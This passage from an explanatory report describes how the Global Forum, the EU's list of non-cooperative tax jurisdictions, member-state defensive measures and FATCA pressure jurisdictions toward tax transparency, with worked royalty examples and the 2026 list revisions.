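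The two cases differ in other ways, and it is not clear that the Global Forum had singled out Jordan before it joined. Still, the comparison shows that a government with bad laws can gain time to change them by joining, and a developing country can also get help. By 2020, nearly all of the 88 developing members had received technical assistance from the Global Forum.

This makes it hard to say how many governments joined because they feared being reviewed as non-members. Membership grew from 89 in 2009 to 161 in 2020 and has kept rising. Some new members may have expected the Global Forum to review them anyway. Others may have wanted the training, or information about their own residents' foreign accounts. The OECD's membership figures do not separate these motives.

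The rule on non-members removes one reason for staying out, since a tax haven that declines to join may be rated anyway. How much that matters depends on what other governments do with the rating.

### Who has to adopt automatic exchange

The Global Forum requires every member to meet the standard on exchange of information on request, so it only has to identify which non-members to review. It does not require automatic exchange of all members, so for that standard it has to choose among members as well.

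In 2014 the Global Forum asked all its members to begin exchanging data by 2017 or 2018, except for developing countries without a financial center. According to the OECD, these countries were exempt because they had relatively little effect on the level playing field and might lack the capacity to collect and protect the data. They could still volunteer. Nearly 100 members had started exchanging data within four years.

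This kind of exemption needs updating because a country without a financial center can develop one. The Global Forum therefore has a process for identifying more "jurisdictions of relevance", which it expects to commit to a date to begin exchanging information. Another 27 jurisdictions have promised to begin between 2019 and 2027, according to the OECD's *Ensuring the Effective Implementation of the AEOI Standard*. Most are developing countries without a financial center that want the data, but the Global Forum identified some through this process.

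Jordan, Kazakhstan, Montenegro and Thailand all volunteered commitments by the end of 2020, while the Global Forum was still examining whether they were relevant. If it had decided that they were, it would have expected them to commit to a particular timeline. Kazakhstan committed for 2021 and the others for 2023. In 2024 the Global Forum published its assessments of the laws that Jordan, Montenegro and Thailand had put in place.

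The timing suggests that the examination had some effect, because a government that volunteers can present the decision as its own. Another explanation is that many developing countries gain from taking part without any pressure, since in 2023 they received data on more than 40 million accounts and sent data on just over 12 million.

Morocco's case shows the limits of voluntary commitments. In 2020 it promised to start exchanging data in 2022. The OECD's *AEOI Commitments* later gave the start date as 2025 and noted that Morocco had still not exchanged any data. The Global Forum identified Morocco as a relevant jurisdiction in 2025, which presumably makes further delay harder to excuse.

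### Looking for crypto providers

The Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework, which the OECD finalised in 2023, extends automatic exchange to crypto-asset transactions. Without it, a taxpayer could move money from a bank that reports to a crypto exchange that does not. The Global Forum worried that this would erode the gains from bank reporting.

For crypto-asset reporting, the Global Forum identified jurisdictions that host relevant crypto-asset service providers, whatever their level of development, rather than starting from its list of members and exempting some. It asked these host jurisdictions to commit to start exchanging information in 2027, or in 2028 if they faced particular difficulties. It also listed several other jurisdictions that might become relevant soon and said it would monitor them, because the crypto market changes quickly. This is probably the closest precedent in tax for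 data centers, since the test is what a jurisdiction has on its territory.

The Global Forum did not need proof before it approached a government. In a letter inviting Estonia to commit, it wrote that its working group had identified the country as "very likely" to be hosting such a sector. A low threshold makes sense at this stage because a mistaken invitation does a government little harm.

Most of the governments the Global Forum approached agreed. By the launch in November 2024, their commitments covered the vast majority of the crypto centers it had identified, according to the OECD's *Global Forum celebrates 15 years of progress and extends tax transparency*. The forum's chair, Gaël Perraud, argued that it was critical for all the centers to take part.

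An archived OECD list names six relevant jurisdictions that had not committed at the time: Argentina, Australia, El Salvador, India, Panama and Vietnam. Several are large economies not usually considered tax havens. The list shows the United States as committed to 2028, although it has not joined the Common Reporting Standard for bank accounts.

The Global Forum's test is about a country's crypto providers, not its users. If a country's residents all trade through a Singapore platform, Singapore has to report on them and their own country has nothing to report. CoinGeek, a trade news site, noted that India, the United States, Pakistan and Vietnam had not signed, even though they ranked highest in the world for crypto adoption, but high adoption only shows that a country has many users.

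The Global Forum says it is still trying to win over the remaining governments. It can publish their names, as the archived list did, but it cannot fine them or tax their companies, so such penalties have to come from other governments.

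## How the EU decides which jurisdictions to list

The EU's finance ministers, meeting as the Council of the EU, adopt the tax blacklist on proposals from the Code of Conduct Group, a committee of member states' tax officials. The Council set up the group in 1998 to examine tax breaks inside the EU, and the group later began to examine jurisdictions outside it.

The Council's *Economic and Financial Affairs Council* (2016) traces the list to two events that year. In January the European Commission proposed measures against corporate tax avoidance, and in April journalists published the Panama Papers, a leak from a Panamanian law firm. Ministers agreed on the listing criteria in November and adopted the first list in December 2017. They could move that fast partly because the Global Forum had just finished its first round of reviews, a starting point that a compute list would not have.

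### Seven criteria in three groups

Ministers published the original criteria in the Council of the EU's *Criteria and process leading to the establishment of the EU list* (2016). A jurisdiction has to meet the criteria on transparency, fair taxation and measures against tax avoidance. Some of the criteria have since changed. The Code of Conduct Group's June progress report, the Council of the EU's *Code of Conduct Group (Business Taxation)* (2026), describes how the Group applies them now.

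Criterion 1.1 covers the automatic exchange of information. In 2016 ministers asked each jurisdiction to start sending data by 2018 and to have arrangements with every member state. The Global Forum has since begun to assess the domestic laws and international agreements behind automatic exchange, and the Group now wants each jurisdiction rated at least "In Place But Needs Improvement" on both. It also expects the data to reach all 27 member states.

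Criterion 1.2 requires a jurisdiction to have an overall rating of at least Largely Compliant from the Global Forum's peer reviews. The hypothetical island would fail if its late answers to Spain lowered its rating to Partially Compliant.

Under criterion 1.3, a jurisdiction should join the multilateral convention on tax assistance. The 2016 wording also accepted a set of treaties that covered every member state. Until the end of June 2019, a jurisdiction could miss one of the three transparency criteria and still pass on transparency, but from July 2018 that one could not be the Global Forum rating. In 2016 ministers also announced a fourth transparency criterion, on beneficial ownership, and in December 2025 they were still asking the Group to work on it.

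The second set of criteria, on fair taxation, goes beyond the Global Forum's remit. Criterion 2.1 rules out harmful preferential regimes, which are special low-tax rules that attract profits from elsewhere. For example, a manufacturer might move its internal loans to a company in a jurisdiction that does not tax foreign income. The company collects €20 million a year in interest from the manufacturer's factories, pays no tax on it and has one part-time director. The Code of Conduct Group accepts that a state may exempt foreign income to avoid taxing it twice, but objects if the exemption comes without rules against abuse or a requirement that the company do real business there.

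A jurisdiction with no corporate tax needs no special rules, so it could pass this test while hosting thousands of such companies. Criterion 2.2 therefore bars it from helping companies attract profits that don't reflect real economic activity there. The Group applies this criterion to about a dozen jurisdictions, including Bermuda, Jersey and the Cayman Islands. A zero rate alone does not put a jurisdiction on the list, which probably spares the EU some of the criticism that weakened the OECD's campaign in 2001.

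The third set of criteria concerns the OECD's minimum standards against profit shifting, which means booking profits where taxes are low instead of where a company does its business. Criterion 3.1 requires a jurisdiction to commit to the standards, and criterion 3.2 requires a positive assessment of how it carries them out. In practice, the Group uses criterion 3.2 to check country-by-country reporting. It asks for reforms only if the jurisdiction is home to the parent company of at least one corporate group above the €750 million threshold. Each year it writes to some of the exempt jurisdictions to ask whether they now have such a parent company.

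OECD bodies supply most of the evidence. For criterion 2.2, the Group mostly relies on the OECD's Forum on Harmful Tax Practices, which checks whether no-tax jurisdictions enforce their rules on real economic activity. If the forum issues a "hard" recommendation, the Group treats the jurisdiction as failing. The forum's standard does not cover investment funds, so the Group monitors those itself in the Bahamas, Bermuda, the British Virgin Islands and the Cayman Islands. After the latest check, it encouraged the Cayman Islands to improve enforcement but did not propose listing them.

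### Choosing whom to screen

The EU applies the criteria only to selected jurisdictions. In late 2016 ministers told the Group to choose candidates by January 2017 from a scoreboard compiled by the Commission. The Group was then to write to the candidates, hold talks by the summer and have results by September.

The Group appointed experts, who did the technical analysis using public sources and information from the jurisdictions. Most jurisdictions chose to take part, according to the Council of the EU. They had good reason to, since the experts could reach a conclusion without their help, much as Global Forum reviewers did with Nicaragua.

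Ministers asked the Group to take account of the limited capacity of developing countries without financial centers. They also decided that the EU would consider listing any jurisdiction that the OECD and the G20 put on their own planned list, even if the Group had not selected it.

The Group still adds jurisdictions to the scope of particular criteria. In 2026 it agreed to warn Morocco that the country now fell under criterion 1.1, because the Global Forum had identified Morocco as relevant to automatic exchange. Ministers have also asked for new indicators to help decide whether the list should cover a different set of jurisdictions.

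### A promise with a deadline

If a jurisdiction fails a criterion, the Group's chair normally writes to its government and asks it to commit to fixing the problem by a certain date. The commitment must come from someone at a high political level, such as a minister. If the government agrees, the Council records the commitment in the monitoring list and regards the jurisdiction as cooperative. The EU list itself covers jurisdictions that missed a deadline or refused to commit, according to the Council of the EU's *EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes*.

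The Group's work on foreign-income exemptions illustrates the process. In December 2019 it told thirteen jurisdictions that it had found such exemptions in their law. It sent nine of them a questionnaire and concluded that three of the nine had acceptable rules. In May 2021 it asked the other six for commitments. Costa Rica, Hong Kong, Malaysia, Qatar and Uruguay agreed, and all five later changed their rules to the Group's satisfaction. Panama did not commit, and that October ministers added this to the reasons for its listing.

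The standard changed during the process. In December 2022 the Group clarified that its guidance also covered capital gains, so Hong Kong and Malaysia had to amend their laws again by the end of 2023.

A jurisdiction can also go through the cycle more than once. The Council of the EU's *Code of Conduct Group report to the Council* (2026) describes the case of the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory in the Caribbean. The Group wrote to the territory in 2021 because it was not doing enough to enforce its rules requiring companies to have real activity there. Its government promised in January 2022 to fix this, but the problems persisted and the Council listed the territory that October. The Council removed it in February 2024 after it took some action. In November 2025 the OECD's forum again urged the territory to check companies and punish those that broke the rules, and the Council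 put it back on the list in February 2026.

The Group proposed listing the territory based on the forum's recommendation, without waiting for a new promise. The territory had already had a chance to comply, although the Group didn't give that as the reason in its report.

Jurisdictions can easily promise reforms, and the Group often extends their deadlines. Most of those on the first monitoring list had until the end of 2018 to finish their reforms, and developing countries had an extra year. Several later got extensions to 2020 or 2021, partly because of the pandemic, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' note *EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes updated* (2026). Brunei committed in January 2025 to reform its exemption by the end of that year. It asked for more time in January 2026, got until 30 June, and received another extension in October.

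Extensions can be reasonable. Brunei had produced draft laws and a timetable, and a parliament can be slow for ordinary reasons. But the Group has no fixed limit on extensions, and Türkiye has appeared in successive sets of conclusions since 2021 without completing its information exchange with every member state.

### How a rating becomes a decision

Criterion 1.2 turns the Global Forum's four ratings into a pass or a fail. The consequences of failing depend on the jurisdiction's rating and on what it promises.

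Under an approach the Group agreed in 2024, a Non-Compliant rating can lead straight to listing. The Global Forum published this rating for Vietnam on 10 November 2025, and ministers listed Vietnam on 17 February 2026. A jurisdiction rated Partially Compliant can usually stay on the monitoring list if it promises to seek an in-depth review from the Global Forum by a set date. Antigua and Barbuda and the Seychelles, both rated Partially Compliant in 2023, were on the monitoring list while they waited for their reviews. They left it in February 2026, after the Global Forum raised both ratings to Largely Compliant.

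A government can promise only to seek a new review, because the Global Forum decides the rating. This gives the Global Forum a say in who leaves the EU list. The EU may accept the Global Forum's agreement to a review, which already signals a likely upgrade, as enough for the time being. When ministers moved Vietnam and Panama to the monitoring list in October 2026, the Global Forum had agreed to review them again but had not yet given them new ratings. The EU list and the ratings can therefore differ for a year or more.

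The EU list also differs from the Global Forum's ratings because the EU screens only the jurisdictions it selects. The Group's June report covers the Global Forum's April upgrades for Belize and Vanuatu but not its Non-Compliant rating for Gabon, published the same day. In October, neither Gabon nor Nicaragua, which is also rated Non-Compliant, was on the EU list or the monitoring list, most likely because the EU has not selected them for screening. A bad rating therefore puts only some jurisdictions at risk of being listed.

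Ministers make the final decision, but the Group seems to decide most of the outcome beforehand. For the February 2026 revision, its subgroup met on 15 January and the full Group on 28 January. The Group's 6 February report recommended adding two jurisdictions and removing three, and ministers adopted all five changes on 17 February. The listed jurisdictions have no vote at any stage.

The 2016 guidelines require the EU to write to each listed jurisdiction without delay, explaining why it is on the list and what it must do to get off. Ministers revised the list six times in 2018 and six times in 2019. Since 2020 they have limited themselves to two revisions a year, in February and October.

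A jurisdiction that misses one revision of the list has to wait months for the next, which gives it a reason to finish its reforms just before a revision. Fiji signed the multilateral convention on 15 January 2026, and Samoa abolished its harmful regime on 20 January. Both had been on the list for years and came off it on 17 February. The timing suggests that both governments had the revision date in mind, though it doesn't prove that the list caused the reforms.

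### The reasons ministers gave in February 2026

Ministers give a reason for each jurisdiction they list. This table condenses the ten reasons in the Council of the EU's *Council conclusions on the revised EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions* (2026). The last column includes only promises and pending reviews mentioned in the entries.

| Jurisdiction | Criterion it failed | Promised or pending step |
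|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | 1.1: no automatic exchange | None |
| Anguilla | 2.2: weak enforcement of rules on real activity | Obtain an in-depth review of exchange on request before 24 July 2026 |
| Guam | 1.1: no automatic exchange | None |
| Palau | 1.3: has not signed and ratified the multilateral convention | None |
| Panama | 2.1: harmful exemption for foreign income | Obtain an in-depth review of exchange on request before 17 July 2026 |
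| Russia | 2.1: harmful regime for international holding companies | None |
| Turks and Caicos Islands | 2.2: weak enforcement of rules on real activity | None |
| US Virgin Islands | 1.1: no automatic exchange; 2.1: three harmful regimes | None |
| Vanuatu | 2.2: attracts profits without real activity | Waiting for an in-depth review of exchange on request |
| Vietnam | 1.2: rating below Largely Compliant | Fix country-by-country reporting in time for the OECD's autumn 2027 report |

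The promises in the last column concern different problems from the failures in the middle one. Anguilla, for example, had promised to improve its exchange of information on request, but it was on the list because of companies without real activity. A promise can keep a jurisdiction from being listed for the problem it covers, but not for other problems the jurisdiction hasn't solved.

The table would have been longer in October 2025, when ministers faulted the three American territories under criterion 1.3 as well (Council of the EU, *Council conclusions on the revised EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions*, 2025). The territories can't enter into international agreements themselves. In December the US Treasury wrote to the Group's chair to explain that existing US treaties gave a legal basis for sharing information held there. The Group accepted this, so the territories met the criterion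 without having to join anything new.

### The list since October 2026

Ministers approved the latest revision on 9 October 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Council updates the EU list of non-cooperative tax jurisdictions* (2026). The Brussels Times, reporting on the Council's release, names the eight jurisdictions on the EU list:

- American Samoa
- Anguilla
- Guam
- Palau
- Russia
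- Turks and Caicos Islands
- US Virgin Islands
- Vanuatu

Panama and Vietnam moved to the monitoring list, and Belize left that list after its upgrade to Largely Compliant. No jurisdiction joined the EU list. Ministers recorded a new deficiency for Anguilla after it failed to fix the problems with its exchange of information, according to HotNews.ro's *UE a scos două țări importante de pe lista sa*, a Romanian report on the Commission's announcement. Vanuatu now has a good enough Global Forum rating but remains on the EU list under criterion 2.2.

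The monitoring list has ten jurisdictions. The table gives the commitments that ministers recorded in February, with the changes from October.

| Jurisdiction | Criterion | What the EU is waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| British Virgin Islands | 1.2 | An in-depth review, which it must obtain by 15 February 2027 |
| Brunei | 2.1 | Reform of its exemption for foreign income, with extra time |
| Eswatini | 2.1 | The OECD forum's final assessment of its special economic zone |
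| Greenland | 3.2 | Better rules on country-by-country reporting |
| Jordan | 1.1 and 3.2 | Better laws on automatic exchange and country-by-country reporting |
| Montenegro | 1.1 and 1.2 | Better laws on automatic exchange; the result of an in-depth review |
| Morocco | 3.2 | Better rules on country-by-country reporting |
| Panama | 1.2 | The result of an in-depth review |
| Türkiye | 1.1 | Automatic exchange with the one member state still missing |
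| Vietnam | 1.2 and 3.2 | The result of an in-depth review; better country-by-country reporting |

Only two of the eight listed jurisdictions, Russia and the US Virgin Islands, had a harmful preferential regime among the reasons for their February entries. The other six are small islands that failed the EU's criteria on information exchange or on companies without real activity. Eight of the ten jurisdictions on the monitoring list have yet to satisfy the EU on some form of reporting or information exchange. The other two, Brunei and Eswatini, are there solely because of their tax regimes.

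Ministers will next revise the list in February 2027. By then the OECD should have published its autumn 2026 report on country-by-country reporting, whose requirements Greenland, Jordan and Morocco promised to meet. The British Virgin Islands' deadline also falls that month. If the Global Forum hasn't granted the territory a review by then, the Group will have to decide whether to propose listing it, even though it has one of the world's largest registries of offshore companies.

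## What listing costs a jurisdiction and its companies

When ministers put a jurisdiction on the EU list, the penalties fall on payments, subsidiaries and investment funds, and its government pays no fine. Member states impose most of these penalties, each under its own law.

In 2017 EU ministers asked every member state to monitor or audit dealings with listed jurisdictions more closely. In December 2019 the Council of the EU issued guidance asking each member state to also adopt at least one of four tax measures by January 2021. A measure counts only if the member state uses it to treat listed jurisdictions worse than others and ends it as soon as possible once the reason for the listing is gone. The last column below shows the position on 30 September 2025, taken from the latest official survey, which the Council published late that year.

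| Measure | How it works | Who pays first | Members applying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of deductions | A company can't subtract the payment from its taxable profit | The payer | 17 |
| Withholding tax | The payer keeps back part of the payment and gives it to its own tax office | The recipient, unless the contract shifts the cost | 15 |
| Controlled foreign company rules | A parent company pays tax on its subsidiary's profits | The parent | 17 |
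| Limits on the dividend exemption | A parent company pays tax on dividends it would normally receive tax-free | The parent | 13 |

### A royalty of €10 million

Suppose a manufacturer earns €40 million a year before paying a €10 million royalty to a company on the hypothetical island, which the EU has now listed. The manufacturer pays corporate tax at 25%. If it can deduct the royalty, it owes 25% of €30 million, or €7.5 million. If its government refuses the deduction, it owes 25% of €40 million, or €10 million. The listing has cost the manufacturer €2.5 million in extra tax but has not yet cost the island anything.

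A withholding tax would be a separate charge. At 20%, the manufacturer sends €2 million to its tax office and €8 million to the island company. The island company bears this cost unless its contract entitles it to the full €10 million after tax. In that case, the manufacturer has to pay €12.5 million, of which €2.5 million goes to the tax office.

The effect also depends on who owns the island company. If it belongs to the manufacturer's group and pays no tax on the island, the royalty was saving the group €2.5 million a year, and refusing the deduction only cancels that saving. A member that also withheld 20% would take €4.5 million in all, and the group would do better to stop paying the royalty.

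If the island company is an independent software developer, there was no saving to cancel. The royalty used to cost the manufacturer €7.5 million after tax and now costs it €10 million, a third more. A developer in an unlisted country could charge €13.3 million at the same after-tax cost to the manufacturer.

Several members therefore limit the effect on ordinary business. Luxembourg and Denmark refuse deductions only for payments to related companies. Italy and Greece allow the deduction if the taxpayer can show that the transaction was real and commercially reasonable. In these four countries, a company that buys from the independent developer faces at most some extra paperwork and perhaps a closer audit because of the listing.

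Listing costs the island's government money only if business leaves. Suppose the government collects €1,000 a year from each of the 60,000 companies on its register. If 5,000 of them move to an unlisted jurisdiction, it loses €5 million a year, and local lawyers and agents lose clients. If the companies stay and their customers pay the extra tax in Europe, the government loses nothing, however large that tax is. As the dentist example suggested, other states can afford a penalty larger than a haven's gain from secrecy, but the penalty will affect the haven's government mainly through its own budget.

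These penalties cost little for the states that impose them. An embargo reduces trade for both sides, whereas refusing a tax deduction brings in revenue. But the company that loses the deduction is often domestic, and it can complain to its own government more effectively than the listed jurisdiction can.

### Subsidiaries and their dividends

Controlled foreign company (CFC) rules tax a parent company on some of a foreign subsidiary's profits even if the subsidiary has not paid them out. If the subsidiary earns €3 million in such profits and the parent's tax rate is 25%, the parent owes up to €750,000.

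The EU's Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive requires all members to have controlled foreign company (CFC) rules, which apply worldwide. These rules count as a defensive measure only if a member makes them stricter for listed jurisdictions. Finland, for example, normally exempts subsidiaries with real economic activity but withdraws the exemption if the jurisdiction is on the EU list. Austria presumes that a subsidiary pays too little tax if its jurisdiction is on the list on the last day of the financial year. Panama left the list on 9 October 2026, so the presumption does not apply for any of that year to an Austrian parent whose Panamanian subsidiary's financial year ends on 31 December.

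The dividend exemption normally prevents double taxation by letting a parent company receive dividends wholly or largely tax-free, since the subsidiary has already paid tax on its profits. If a member state withdraws the exemption, a €4 million dividend costs a parent taxed at 25% another €1 million in tax. Slovakia taxes dividends from listed jurisdictions at 35%. Belgium withdraws the exemption without letting the taxpayer argue that the subsidiary is genuine. Ireland introduced an exemption for certain foreign dividends only in 2025 and excluded listed jurisdictions from the start.

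A parent company can avoid both measures by moving its subsidiary elsewhere, so they may be the more threatening ones for a listed jurisdiction that depends on company registrations.

### Audits, disclosure and EU money

In response to listing, every EU member state except Cyprus audits taxpayers more closely, monitors certain transactions, or does both. Belgian companies, for example, must report payments totaling more than €100,000 a year to listed jurisdictions. The rule also covers jurisdictions that have not substantially implemented the standard on exchange of information on request, so, as worded, a bad Global Forum rating could trigger the reporting duty without an EU listing. Sweden also applies its audits and monitoring to jurisdictions on the EU's monitoring list.

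The disclosure rules come from EU directives. One of them, DAC6, requires advisers or taxpayers to report certain cross-border arrangements to the tax authorities. Many are reportable only if a tax advantage is one of the main benefits. But according to the law firm Arendt's *Turks and Caicos Islands and Vietnam added to EU list*, a tax-deductible payment to a related company in a listed jurisdiction is reportable whatever its purpose. The manufacturer would have to report the royalty if it went to a sister company, but this rule would not cover a royalty to the independent developer.

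Large groups must also publish country-by-country reports. They can generally combine their figures for jurisdictions outside the EU, but must give separate figures for each one on the EU list on 1 March of the financial year, according to the accounting firm EY's *EU issues revised list of noncooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes* (2026). They must also give separate figures for any jurisdiction that was on the monitoring list on 1 March in two consecutive years. Companies can delay publishing commercially sensitive information for up to five years, but not for jurisdictions on either list.

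The manufacturer's report might therefore show €10 million of profit and no employees on the island. The manufacturer would owe no extra tax as a result, but journalists and campaign groups could use the figures. Panama and Vietnam were both still on the EU list on 1 March 2026, so corporate groups will have to show them separately for that year, even though both were removed in October.

Listing also restricts how public money can be routed through a jurisdiction. EY reports that in March 2018 the European Commission adopted rules to stop EU development and investment funds from passing through entities in listed jurisdictions, though projects located there can still receive EU money. Suppose an investment fund on a listed island collects money from an EU institution and other investors to build solar plants in Kenya. To keep the EU's contribution, the fund would probably have to re-register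 elsewhere. The plants would still get built, but the island would lose the fund's fees and the work for its accountants.

Ministers have also asked member states and EU institutions to take the list into account in foreign policy, economic relations and development cooperation. This request is much vaguer than a tax rate, and a small state may find it hard to tell whether it lost a particular grant or agreement because it was listed. Member states can add their own penalties. In Germany, for example, a listing affected companies claiming pandemic aid, according to KPMG's *Measures against tax havens* (2024).

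### The German act

Germany's Act Combating Tax Avoidance and Unfair Tax Competition, which came into force on 1 July 2021, is meant to deter people and companies from starting or continuing business with non-cooperative jurisdictions (Freyer 2021, *Mit dem Steueroasen-Abwehrgesetz gegen die Steuerflucht*, written for Germany's trade promotion agency). The act contains all four measures in the EU guidance and gives taxpayers extra duties to cooperate with the tax office.

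The act applies only to jurisdictions that the government names in a separate ordinance, which does not simply copy the EU list, according to Chambers' *International Tax 2026* (2026). When the EU adds or removes a jurisdiction, nothing changes for German companies under the act until the government amends the ordinance. The amendment for Panama and Vietnam was still expected in November 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Tax Blacklist (October 2026)* (2026).

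The measures then take effect at different times. The accounting firm BDO gives the order. If a jurisdiction enters the ordinance in December 2026, the timetable looks like this:

- From 2027, German payers withhold tax.
- From 2029, dividends from companies there and profits on selling their shares lose their usual tax relief.
- From 2030, companies can no longer deduct payments to the jurisdiction.

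Under the finance ministry's 2023 draft guidance, the delayed measures apply to a jurisdiction only if the ordinance has named it continuously until they take effect, according to the tax firm WTS's *TaxWeekly 42 2023* (2023). A jurisdiction that left the list and later returned would therefore start the count again. The refusal of deductions affects only jurisdictions that stay listed for years. Vietnam spent only eight months on the EU list, so it should not reach that stage unless the EU lists it again.

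The withholding tax covers interest, insurance premiums, fees for services and payments for goods, if the income would otherwise escape German tax on non-residents. The rate is 15%, plus a solidarity surcharge of 5.5% of the tax. On a €10 million consulting fee, the German client withholds about €1.58 million. If the client has agreed to bear the tax, the basic rate rises to 17.82% of the agreed fee (KPMG 2024). With the surcharge, the client pays about €1.88 million on top of the fee.

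Under the German act, a company does not pay all four penalties on the same income. The act refuses a deduction only if the withholding tax does not apply, so the hypothetical €4.5 million bill for losing the deduction and paying a withholding tax could not arise. The CFC rules apply only to the extent that the dividend rules do not. A company can also keep its dividend exemption if it proves that the listed jurisdiction withheld tax on the dividend.

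The act can also conflict with Germany's tax treaties. Germany may have promised in a treaty to exempt dividends from the other state, but the act overrides such promises for dividends and share sales. According to Chambers, German law permits this because tax treaties generally rank as ordinary federal statutes, so the legislature can override one with a later statute if it does so deliberately and clearly. The other state might still regard the override as a breach of the treaty, and the EU guidance calls for measures that respect international obligations.

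Other members avoid that conflict. Croatia does not charge its 20% withholding tax if it has a double taxation treaty with the jurisdiction. Cyprus keeps to its treaties at first but may seek to renegotiate one if the partner stays on the EU list for three years in a row. A listed jurisdiction with many treaties may therefore be better protected than one with none.

### One list, 27 sets of penalties

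All 27 members apply at least one of the four tax measures, but nine apply only one. France, Germany, Lithuania, Portugal, Slovenia and Spain apply all four. The table shows what would happen to the €10 million royalty in six member states, using the rates in the Council's survey.

| Member | Withheld from the royalty | Can the payer deduct it? | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malta | Nothing | Yes | Its only measure concerns dividends that Maltese companies receive |
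| Luxembourg | Nothing | No | Only payments to related companies |
| Cyprus | €1 million | Yes | Only transactions between related parties |
| Ireland | €2 million | Yes | Only payments to related companies |
| Slovakia | €3.5 million | Yes, once it has paid | Covers all payments to companies in listed jurisdictions |
| France | €7.5 million | No | 75% rate only for jurisdictions that fail criterion 2.2 |

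The seemingly prohibitive French rate applies only to jurisdictions listed for attracting profits without real activity. Based on the reasons ministers gave in February 2026, those are Anguilla, the Turks and Caicos Islands and Vanuatu. The rate would not apply to a royalty that a French company paid to Russia or Guam.

Companies could also use these differences to avoid the stricter rules. A French group could try to route a royalty through a Maltese subsidiary, which would then pay the island company without any penalty. General rules against tax abuse might cover this, but the tax office would have to discover the arrangement and prove its purpose. In 2025, Cyprus added a rule against avoiding its own withholding tax in this way.

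Members have this much freedom because the 2019 guidance is not formally binding, as Simmons & Simmons' *EU black list* points out. A member that wants to keep its offshore business can satisfy the guidance with whichever measure disturbs that business least. A member may also choose a mild measure for innocent reasons, such as already having suitable CFC rules in its tax code. The survey records which laws exist, but it is much harder to tell how often tax offices use them. In December 2025 ministers welcomed the survey and asked for further work on whether the measures are effective, according to the Council of the EU.

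The Commission has worked to improve coordination among EU member states, but its latest tax proposals would not make their penalties for listed jurisdictions uniform. On 24 June 2026 it proposed a directive amending six EU tax laws, mainly to simplify them for business. The European Commission (2026) estimates that its whole simplification package would save companies about €7.9 billion.

One clause in the European Commission's Tax Omnibus proposal would require member states to ensure that interest and royalties are taxed at least once. According to KPMG's *European Commission issues Tax Omnibus proposal*, the clause addresses payments to recipients in non-EU jurisdictions that have no corporate tax or a zero rate on such income. Because the clause depends on a jurisdiction's tax rate rather than on the EU list, it could reach the British Virgin Islands, which is only on the EU's monitoring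 list, and miss Russia, which is on the EU list but taxes companies.

A companion proposal to revise DAC6 would, among other changes, partly exempt groups subject to the 15% minimum tax if they receive no benefit that takes them below that rate, according to *The DAC recast* by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars. Some payments to listed jurisdictions might then go unreported.

None of this is law yet. All member states must agree to the directive, according to Baker McKenzie's *European Commission publishes EU tax simplification package* (2026), so a low-tax member could block any stricter rule. If they agree, they would generally have until 31 December 2028 to implement it, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Commission proposes Taxation Omnibus to simplify direct taxation and boost EU competitiveness* (2026).

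### FATCA and the choice it gives a bank

The United States put pressure directly on banks with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010. It requires foreign banks and other financial institutions to identify and report accounts that belong to American taxpayers. Since July 2014, if a bank refuses, anyone who pays it interest or dividends from American sources must generally withhold 30% of the payment.

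Suppose a bank in a tax haven owns $500 million of American corporate bonds that pay 4%, or $20 million a year. It pays its depositors 3.5%, or $17.5 million, which leaves a profit of $2.5 million. A 30% withholding tax on the full $20 million takes $6 million and turns that profit into a $3.5 million loss. The tax also applies to American securities that the bank holds for its customers, who could move to a bank that reports.

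FATCA penalizes the institution that has the information, so a bank can escape the withholding tax by reporting, even if its government has done nothing. For chips, that institution would probably be the data center's operator. Under the EU's measures, a company with perfect records in a listed jurisdiction gets the same treatment as a shell company there, and both have to wait for their government to change the law.

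Bank secrecy or data protection laws in some countries prohibited banks from complying on their own, which gave those banks a strong reason to ask their governments for help. More than 110 jurisdictions have reached agreements with the United States. Under the most common type, banks send the data to their own tax authority, which forwards it to the American one. The United States thus put pressure on governments through banks that wanted to stay in the American market, without any list of uncooperative states.

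FATCA's withholding threat depends on the size of the American securities market. Few international banks can do without American securities, but if a smaller country passed the same law, many banks would probably sell its bonds. FATCA also made American customers more expensive to serve, and some foreign banks closed those customers' accounts instead of reporting them. In 2018 the US Treasury proposed dropping a plan to extend the withholding tax to the proceeds of selling securities, because it thought the existing tax was already a strong enough incentive.

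The pressure could work even without an agreement between governments. The United States broke off talks with Russia on such an agreement in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, but Russian banks still faced the 30% tax. That June, the Russian parliament passed a law that allowed the banks to report to foreign tax authorities.

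## Whether reviews and lists have changed behaviour

Russia changed its law only weeks before the American tax took effect, so the connection is fairly clear. Reviews and lists usually work over years, on governments under several kinds of pressure at once, so their effects are much harder to isolate.

Success could mean that a government passes a new law, that its tax office answers foreign requests better, or that taxpayers hide less money. One doesn't guarantee the next. The hypothetical island could require partnerships to record their owners, but Spain would gain nothing until somebody enforced the rule. Even if Spain then got every answer it asked for, its tax evaders might already have moved their accounts to another island.

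### New laws and new memberships

The EU's announcement presented ministers' removal of three jurisdictions from the EU list in February 2026 as a sign of the list's impact on the spread of international standards, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU updates its list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes*. But governments worldwide were tightening their tax laws in those years, and the OECD, the World Bank and the United States were pressing them too. Measuring the EU's contribution requires a comparison with similar jurisdictions that the EU did not pressure.

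Collin (2020), in *Does the threat of being blacklisted change behavior?*, found comparable jurisdictions in the scoreboard that the European Commission used to choose which ones to screen. The Commission ranked jurisdictions on their economic ties to the EU, financial activity and stability, then converted the ranks into scores from 0 to 100, with lower scores for higher ranks. A jurisdiction qualified for screening if it scored below 60 on ties, below 40 on financial activity and below 70 on stability. One with scores of 59, 39 and 69 would qualify, while a nearly identical one with 61, 41 and 71 would not.

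Collin combined the three scores into one distance from the threshold. For example, a jurisdiction with scores of 50, 50 and 80 misses by ten points on financial activity and ten on stability, so its distance is −20. Using a regression discontinuity design, he then estimated how reform varied with distance on each side of the threshold and looked for a jump at the threshold. Without an EU effect, there should be no jump.

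The EU exempted some jurisdictions that met the threshold for screening, mainly the least developed countries, so the jump in the chance of reform at the threshold understates the effect of being screened. If crossing the threshold raised the chance of screening by 70 percentage points and the chance of reform by 35, for example, the estimated effect of screening would be 35 divided by 70, or 50 percentage points.

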